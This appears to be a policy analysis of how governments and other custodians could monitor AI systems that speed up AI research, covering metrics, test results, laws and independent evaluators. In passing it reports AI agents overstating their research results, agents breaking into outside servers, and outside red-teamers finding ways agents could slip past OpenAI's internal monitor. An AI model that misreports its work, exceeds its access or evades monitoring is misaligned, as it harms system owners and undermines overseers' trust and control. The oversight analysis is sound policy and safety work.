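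Agencies can partly replace anonymity with delay, since a developer loses little if its figure is published a year late. The figure would still help historians and economists, but a minister deciding whether AI research was speeding up too fast would need it while it was still secret.

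## Can these institutes monitor AI that speeds up AI research?

The institutes can test how good a model is at AI research, but monitoring AI self-acceleration also requires evidence about how a company works. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can demand any of that evidence. The US center's published duties don't mention AI self-acceleration.

### The evidence a monitor would need

A monitor would want five kinds of acceleration data from each developer:

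- the share of research tasks that AI does, from writing code to choosing the next experiment
- measured speed-ups, meaning how much sooner the work finishes
- computing power by use, including how much goes to AI agents doing research inside the company
- the gap between the best model the company uses internally and the best one it has released
- human oversight of AI-run research, such as how much of the AI's work people check and what it may do without permission.

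*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover most of this list. Some are fairly easy to collect, such as the number of researchers at a company or the percentage of its research and development (R&D) spending that goes on computing. Others are harder to collect, such as the number of defects in AI-written code that human reviewers missed.

Most of these metrics are ambiguous on their own. Computing's share of spending should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore want to read the metrics together. For instance, they would worry if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased.

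They advise governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with computing use, computing's share of spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tried to subvert research, such as by sabotaging an experiment.

None of the 14 metrics directly measures the gap between internal and released models, so a monitor would have to add one that does. Companies may already have a suitable record. For its Astra model, OpenAI introduced a mandatory check on the model's behavior before wider use inside the company. An institute that knew when each model passed that check could compare that date with the public release date.

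Speed-ups are the hardest item to measure well. Staff surveys are easy to run, but people misjudge their own speed. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown result is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

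### Why one number misleads

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days. AI now does 80 percent of the work, ten times as fast as people did, and the rest is unchanged. The AI's part shrinks from 80 days to 8, and the other 20 days remain. The project takes 28 days, so it goes only about 3.6 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the AI finished its part instantly, people would still need their 20 days, and the project could never go more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It gives very different results for figures that sound alike:

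| Share of work done by AI | Speed of that work | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | Instant | 5 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

An official who knew only that AI did 80 percent of the work could not tell whether research was going 1.7 or five times faster. The last few percentage points also matter most. If AI does its share of the work ten times faster, raising that share from 80 to 95 percent nearly doubles the overall speed of research.

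Companies can also calculate the share differently. In the 28-day project, AI works for 8 days, or 29 percent of the time. One company could honestly report 29 percent, while another with an identical project could honestly report 80 percent, based on how long the work used to take.

The same problem affects the memo in which a developer tells the US center that AI does 60 percent of its research coding. If coding used to take half of the researchers' time, AI does 30 percent of the research work. If AI does that share ten times faster than the researchers did, research as a whole goes about 1.4 times faster. An official who mistook 60 percent of the coding for 60 percent of the research would estimate that it goes 2.2 times faster.

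The formula could underestimate how much progress speeds up, because it assumes that the company does the same work as before, whereas cheap AI labor lets a company run experiments it would once have skipped. Experiments also need chips, and agents don't speed up research while they wait for them, so a monitor needs to know how a company divides its computing power.

### What the latest tests found

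In most public tests in the second half of 2026, AI could do the engineering in a research project but struggled to produce a good new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its researchers chose a recent training method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked AI agents that had never seen the method to invent something as good.

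The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, so an institute that relies on a model's account of its own research could be misled.

Two newer models did better without fully matching the method, but their training data already included it. A test like this is no longer a fair measure of invention once a model has been trained on the answer, so an institute would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

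*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most tests of AI research ability use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check, while real research is much broader. To test broader research, the researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though their authors were unusually well placed to judge the agents' work.

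In August, Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents the narrower problem of improving an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. No agent came up with a fundamentally new method, but the company found large differences between models in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. An institute that tested only one company's model could therefore badly misjudge other companies' models.

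In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two in the title, met the group's standard for an employee. Epoch AI doesn't build frontier models, so this is weaker evidence about research at the companies that do.

These results may soon be out of date. On November 20, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

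The companies' own figures sound much more dramatic. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, and that output per researcher more than doubled with it, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Twice as many tokens could mean twice as much research, or just longer drafts and more failed attempts.

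Sol also carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself, from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about direction in its work with Claude. It added that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help.

The tests and the company figures can both be right, because AI may do most of the tasks in a project and still be unable to complete a good project alone. The work left to people then limits the overall speed, as in the 28-day example.

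A shared list of tasks would make such claims easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than 60 tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgments, and it calls the list a first attempt. But an institute could ask every developer to rate the same tasks each quarter. Comparing those ratings would be more useful than comparing one company's claims about tokens with another's claims about decisions.

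### What the US center may look at

NIST tells the US center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the words "such as" leave room for other risks. The center must also assess the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems, a duty broad enough to include their skill at AI research. It already tested models on AI development in 2024.

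It has also kept working on relevant methods, with a November 2026 draft on how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Similar experiments could measure how much a model speeds up AI researchers, if a developer let its staff take part.

The other items on the list are facts about a company rather than capabilities of a model. The center could ask how a developer divides its computing power or how often people review AI-written code, but the developer could refuse. Asking would also take staff time at a small center with other priorities.

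Internal deployment is the largest gap in what these institutes can monitor. The 2024 MOUs promised access before and after a model's public release, and the June 2026 order offers the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. If a developer finished a model in January, used it for research until July and then released it, the center might first see the model in June, after it had been speeding up the company's research for five months. If the developer never released the model, the center might never see it.

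The center has tested unreleased models, so some developers may give it access earlier than they have to. But the order defines the models it covers by their hacking ability, so a model that excels at AI research but is ordinary at hacking might fall outside the review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that it was still unclear which models the unpublished framework covers.

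### What the UK institute measures

The UK institute's interests fit the list better. It already tests how well AI systems do AI research, and it has examined whether models would sabotage safety research, which is relevant to human oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on autonomy includes RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests for the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining server space. Those skills are different from research ability, and a model could have either without the other.

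AISI has also looked for better ways to measure automation. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* explains that the institute paid Epoch AI to find out why researchers' predictions differ and how they would test the relevant abilities. That is sensible preparation, but interviews can't establish how fast a particular company is automating its research.

The institute depends on its agreements for that. Google DeepMind's memorandum includes exchanging information on "indicators of accelerating AI progress", which gives the institute a reason to ask for every item on the list. The company can still decide which indicators to share, and the institute has no similar basis for asking OpenAI or Anthropic, at least not a public one.

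### Rules on internal use in California and Europe

California regulates internal deployment more directly than the federal government does. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

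SB 53 also requires these developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few regular reports on internal deployment that any American government receives. But the summaries cover risk, not research speed, so a developer could truthfully report that it considers the risk low without mentioning that AI does 60 percent of its research coding.

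The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for large-scale risks.

The Code's weakness is that the detailed report on a model is normally due only when the model goes on sale. A recital in the AI Act (a passage explaining the law's purpose) also says that the duties on developers should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, unless the model affects people's rights.

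A developer could argue that its research model is purely internal. The Commission could answer that a model used to build the next commercial product is essential to that product. No court appears to have decided the point, and the Act's separate exemption for research raises a similar doubt. The office's power to demand information is therefore strongest for models already on the EU market and least certain for models that only the company's researchers use.

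California and the EU both rely heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Companies often promised to act only "as appropriate", which is too vague for a regulator to enforce easily, and none clearly defined how much risk it would accept. Some companies may have improved their frameworks since 2025.

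### Proposals for regular disclosure

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

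ARI had already published a broader plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August. It would cover companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would report to the government on the automation of their research every quarter and within four business days of discovering a major change. ARI adapted this schedule from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

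The August plan relies mainly on numbers that officials can audit. A developer would report how much computing power it devotes to autonomous AI work in each category of research, and how much of the AI's output people examine. The developer's own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, would only supplement those figures.

The review rate could reveal a problem that a company's staff did not cause. Suppose AI agents make 2,000 changes to a company's code each week and people check 400 of them, or 20 percent. If the agents' output grows to 10,000 changes and the staff still check 400, the rate falls to 4 percent and the number of unchecked changes rises from 1,600 to 9,600 a week.

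ARI would also have the government judge whether oversight is meaningful. Officials would consider whether people can and do step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and whether the volume and speed of that work leave enough time to check it properly. This is a better test than the review rate alone, because a tired employee can approve 400 changes without understanding them.

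The plan sets fairly strong rules for a custodian. It keeps the filings confidential under suitable security controls and relies on existing FOIA exemptions to protect trade secrets. The public would get a yearly combined report and summaries of the companies' safety and oversight data. With so few companies, even the combined report would need care to avoid revealing any one company's data.

ARI also promises that the government would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. But candor would still carry some risk, because findings from the filings could lead to stricter reporting and new safety standards. Under the same plan, senior officials could also halt a developer's work for 72 hours in an emergency before asking a court for more time, though that power may be justified.

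The auditable figures also don't measure how much AI speeds up research. One company could devote 30 percent of its computing power to research agents that achieve very little, while another could get much more from 10 percent. The government would need experiments or company records to find out how much faster the research was going.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors public disclosure, including of companies' progress toward automating AI research, and would reserve only particularly sensitive details for the government. It notes that the vast majority of this information isn't subject to any disclosure requirement. IFP would have the US center help defense and intelligence agencies write guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test them in a government facility. This would make the center a better custodian, but it wouldn't give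 the center any more data on how AI is speeding up AI research.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the US center a basis in law and $100 million a year, about ten times its reported allocation, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The draft's disclosure rules resemble those of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The money would let the center hire people who understand data on how AI speeds up AI research, but rules like these would not by themselves provide much of that data.

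Under a Senate measure that followed in September, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Unlike the center, the commission has experience taking companies to court, but it would probably need technical help to judge whether a figure about AI research was misleading.

By December 4, three stronger proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a model kept inside the company might not need approval.

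The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing this problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work inside the largest banks. They could see which models researchers use and how the company divides its computing power, without waiting for a model release. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which officials could hardly enforce without data on how much AI is speeding up research. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in AI development.

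Some people oppose these bills because they think slowing AI development would be a mistake. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation warns of an alliance between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to limit the pace of AI. The think tank prefers a coalition that would strengthen American leadership and speed up the use of AI.

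### Are the existing mandates enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the institutes' mandates unchanged. The US center may already test AI's research ability, the UK institute does so, and California and the EU have rules that cover at least some of companies' internal use of AI. Companies also publish figures voluntarily. Public tests suggest that AI can't yet run good research projects alone, so governments may have time to learn more before they demand sensitive data.

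Good measurements are also scarce. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of AI speeding up its own development and proposed a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, replied that the plan relied on methods that don't exist yet, including metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If Congress wrote a poor metric into law, companies might spend years improving their scores on it while telling officials little.

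Existing mandates are a weak basis for monitoring because they let institutes ask developers for information but don't entitle them to an answer. The figures that companies publish voluntarily are also hard to use, because OpenAI's figures on tokens can't be compared with Anthropic's on decisions, and each company chose what to publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the companies' metrics don't show whether staff still understand the research that AI does for them.

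The public tests are less reassuring than they seem, because they mostly use models that anyone can buy. If a company's internal model is six months ahead, a government that waits for a public model to pass the test will learn about the capability six months late, and by then the internal model may have helped build its successor.

The lack of good metrics is a reason to start a confidential trial now. A report that AI does 80 percent of a company's research means much more to an official who knows the figure was 60 percent a year earlier. Nobody can reliably collect the earlier figure once the company has reorganized its work around AI agents. ARI makes the related point that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the best time to set up reporting is before it seems urgent.

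Skeptics have a stronger case when they ask what officials would do with the answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that the companies have not proposed levels at which their metrics would trigger limits. If an official learned that a company's research had gone from 1.4 to 3.6 times its old speed, no existing rule would determine whether to do nothing, ask more questions or intervene. ARI would have each developer set such thresholds in advance and the government judge whether they were adequate. Without thresholds of some kind, a new reporting duty could expose valuable secrets and change very little.

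Some improvements don't need a new law. Britain and Google DeepMind could define the "indicators" in their memorandum, starting with how much computing power goes to each use, the review rate and the date each new model enters wide internal use. The commerce secretary could add research automation to the US center's duties, since Congress didn't write the current ones. The center could also ask developers to grant access when internal use begins instead of shortly before release. All of this would still be voluntary, and the company whose research was accelerating fastest would have the strongest reason to decline because it would have the most valuable secrets to protect.

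## Would another custodian do better?

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator rather than a government institute, study how fast Anthropic's own research was accelerating. An independent evaluator is one of four alternatives to government custody. The others are an industry body, a new statutory agency or national laboratory, and a clearinghouse that accredits and pays evaluators. A good custodian needs access to the data, legal protection for it, independence from both companies and politicians, and some way to act on what it learns.

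### METR at OpenAI

Outsiders can see a great deal of a developer's confidential information without taking any of it away. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the system OpenAI uses to check its internal AI agents for misalignment, meaning behavior their makers didn't intend. They could read OpenAI's internal code, documents and the monitoring system's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). They had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

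The two researchers estimated that 75 to 94 percent of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. They also found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor. OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report. OpenAI redacted the details of one attack from the public account, which is reasonable because those details could help someone repeat it.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit had checked this when they published on October 22. METR would need another invitation to check the patches, whereas a bank examiner who works at a bank all year can go back and see whether problems were fixed.

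### METR at Anthropic

METR had much less information when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

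A second METR team already had deeper access. It worked inside the company for about eleven weeks, until October 29, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. No government institute is publicly known to have received acceleration data this detailed.

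METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did have the right to reveal the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and government institutes should ask for the same right.

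Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The company was able to do this even though that division is among the facts a monitor most needs.

On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had recently updated it, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). METR could publicly disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold but could not make the company act.

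Outside scrutiny can help before the outsider reads anything, because developers may find problems while gathering the data. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which led them to a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

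### Can an evaluator afford to criticize?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, though it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyze data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government institute with voluntary agreements has the same worry.

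METR has criticized Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence.

METR can also publish, an advantage the US center has mostly lost. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

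A nonprofit evaluator gives a developer's data less legal protection than a government institute does. It isn't subject to the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so a journalist can't request its files, but a court or a congressional committee can still demand them. The developer depends on its contract and on trade secret law. The evaluator also needs security as strong as a much larger organization's, and METR had two near misses of its own in 2026.

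METR acts mainly by informing people who have power. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators can pass a law in response, but that takes far longer than training a new model.

### The OpenAI dismissals

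An evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

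OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak, who once worked at the UK institute, said OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's own agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing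 them.

Neither side appears to have published the disputed messages, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds. But employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, and the three researchers fear this has already happened. METR and Redwood still published their unflattering findings about OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, so the dispute did not end outside scrutiny of OpenAI.

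A contract could reduce the problem by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator. If the evaluator were a government examiner, Congress could go further and make it illegal to punish an employee for answering its questions.

### An industry body

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have agreed to share information through it, but few details of the agreement are public, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Such a body suits warnings about attacks, since every member gains from hearing about a new jailbreak. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats came second in importance.

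An industry body would be a poor custodian of acceleration data because its other members are the competitors a developer most wants to keep the data from. Sharing competitively sensitive information can also break antitrust law. Companies already worry about this, and in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law permits.

The forum could hire staff to keep each member's figures from the other members. But the companies control the forum, so its staff could hardly restrain a member. If the members agreed to slow down when research accelerated too fast, they might face an antitrust case for restricting output.

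### An agency, a laboratory or a clearinghouse

A new statutory agency could have everything METR lacks, including the power to demand records and a secrecy law of its own. The bills before Congress in December would create roughly this kind of regulator. Its weakness would be political. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the expertise and independence of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of an independent commission.

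A national laboratory would be further from politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one that an outside organization would run for the Commerce Department, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. It could offer more competitive pay than the government. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up.

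Some of the laboratory's staff could get security clearances, but one of its proposed jobs is to determine whether AI models have capabilities that might warrant export controls. A developer that remembers the June 2026 directive would hesitate to give its test results to the people who advise on the next one. The laboratory's staff would also be contractors, whom the Trade Secrets Act may not cover.

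The clearinghouse in the Federation's other proposal could operate without holding developer data. It would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each one. Developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and auditors wouldn't lose income for finding something unwelcome.

That addresses a real problem, because evaluation is becoming a business. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market.

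But a company that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave an opt-in scheme. An administration embarrassed by an auditor's findings could also press a federal clearinghouse to withdraw the auditor's accreditation.

As of early December 2026, the options compare like this:

| Custodian | Access | Legal protection | Independence from companies | Independence from politicians | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
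| US center and UK institute | Voluntary; good for models, poor for company records | General laws and unpublished agreements | Moderate; they need companies' goodwill | Weak in the US, better in the UK | Can advise officials who have power |
| Independent evaluator | Deepest known, but companies can narrow it | Contract and trade secret law; no FOIA requests | Moderate; it also needs goodwill | Strong | Publicity and advice |
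| Industry body | Little public detail | Contract, with antitrust risk | Very weak | Strong | Only what members agree to |
| Statutory agency | Compulsory if Congress allows it | Could have its own secrecy law | Fairly strong | Weak | Orders and fines |
| National laboratory | Voluntary unless Congress changes that | Mostly contract | Fairly strong | Moderate; its sponsor controls the budget | Advice |
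| Clearinghouse | Through the auditors it assigns | Depends on accreditation terms | Stronger than when companies choose | Moderate | Can discipline auditors, not developers |

### The case for government custody, and the case against it

Governments can give staff security clearance to read the secrets that some weapons and hacking tests require. This is a strong argument for governments to test dangerous capabilities. It is a much weaker argument for them to hold acceleration data, because a tester needs no clearance to measure how a company divides its computing power or how much AI-written code people review.

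Governments can also legally require companies to hand over records. In principle this is their greatest advantage, since a company with something to hide can refuse a nonprofit's request. But the US center and the UK institute lack this power, and METR has obtained more company records by invitation than either is known to have received. The EU AI Office has the power but has hardly used it yet.

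An elected government, unlike METR, has a mandate to decide how to weigh a company's secrets against public safety. That argument is much weaker when the government hides its findings from voters, as the US government has largely done since June.

The main objection to government custody is that officials may use the data for political ends or against the company that supplied it. Officials will make decisions about powerful models anyway, and will make worse ones if they know less, but this is a stronger reason to tell them what testers conclude than to give them the files.

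Any custodian risks capture, in which it comes to serve the companies it examines. The evidence on staff moving between government and industry is mixed, and METR's experience with the job offer shows that nonprofits have the same problem. METR disclosed the offer, whereas the center and the UK institute don't routinely disclose such things.

The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, because private custodians keep secrets too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. If each verdict rests on an expert's private judgment, other researchers can't test it and the field can't develop standards.

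Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the opposing view, that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are legitimate, but publishing the figures after a delay would ease the commercial one and let researchers assess the custodian's earlier judgments.

### One body to hold the data, another to act

Governments could also split the custodian's job so that officials learn the conclusions without holding the files. One body would keep the records and do the measuring. A second body, with legal powers, would receive only a short summary in a form everyone had agreed on beforehand.

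The developer whose memo reports that AI does 60 percent of its research coding, for example, would show the first body its coding records, its use of computing power and its review rates. Every quarter, that body would tell the regulator roughly how much faster the research was going, how certain it was of that estimate, and whether people were still checking the AI's work properly. The regulator would not see the 60 percent figure or learn which projects got the most computing power. A statistical agency couldn't do the first body's job, because its pledge would forbid it to report on one company to a regulator.

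Much would depend on who writes the summary. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An official who had promised to act at two might be reassured by Anthropic's public wording but start asking questions after reading METR's.

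The summary should therefore contain numbers, including the uncertainty. Lawmakers would still have to decide what triggers action. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required action when the best estimate reached 2 would not be triggered, but one that required action when the interval included 2 would be. The second rule would cause more false alarms but miss fewer real accelerations.

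The developer could check the summary for secrets but should not be able to veto its findings. The body that wrote the summary should have the right to disclose any deletion. METR's terms for the acceleration study show that a company will accept this right.

A summary couldn't justify a serious order by itself, because the developer would challenge the order and a judge would want evidence. The regulator would then have to demand the records directly from the developer, which the EU AI Office can do and the US center can't. The regulator would see that developer's secrets, but no other company's, and it would have to state its purpose.

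The UK institute could plausibly hold the data under such a scheme, since it has skilled staff and no power to punish developers. The US center is a less natural choice while it belongs to the department that controls exports. In the US, an evaluator such as METR could hold the company records, and the center's security-cleared staff could run the classified tests.
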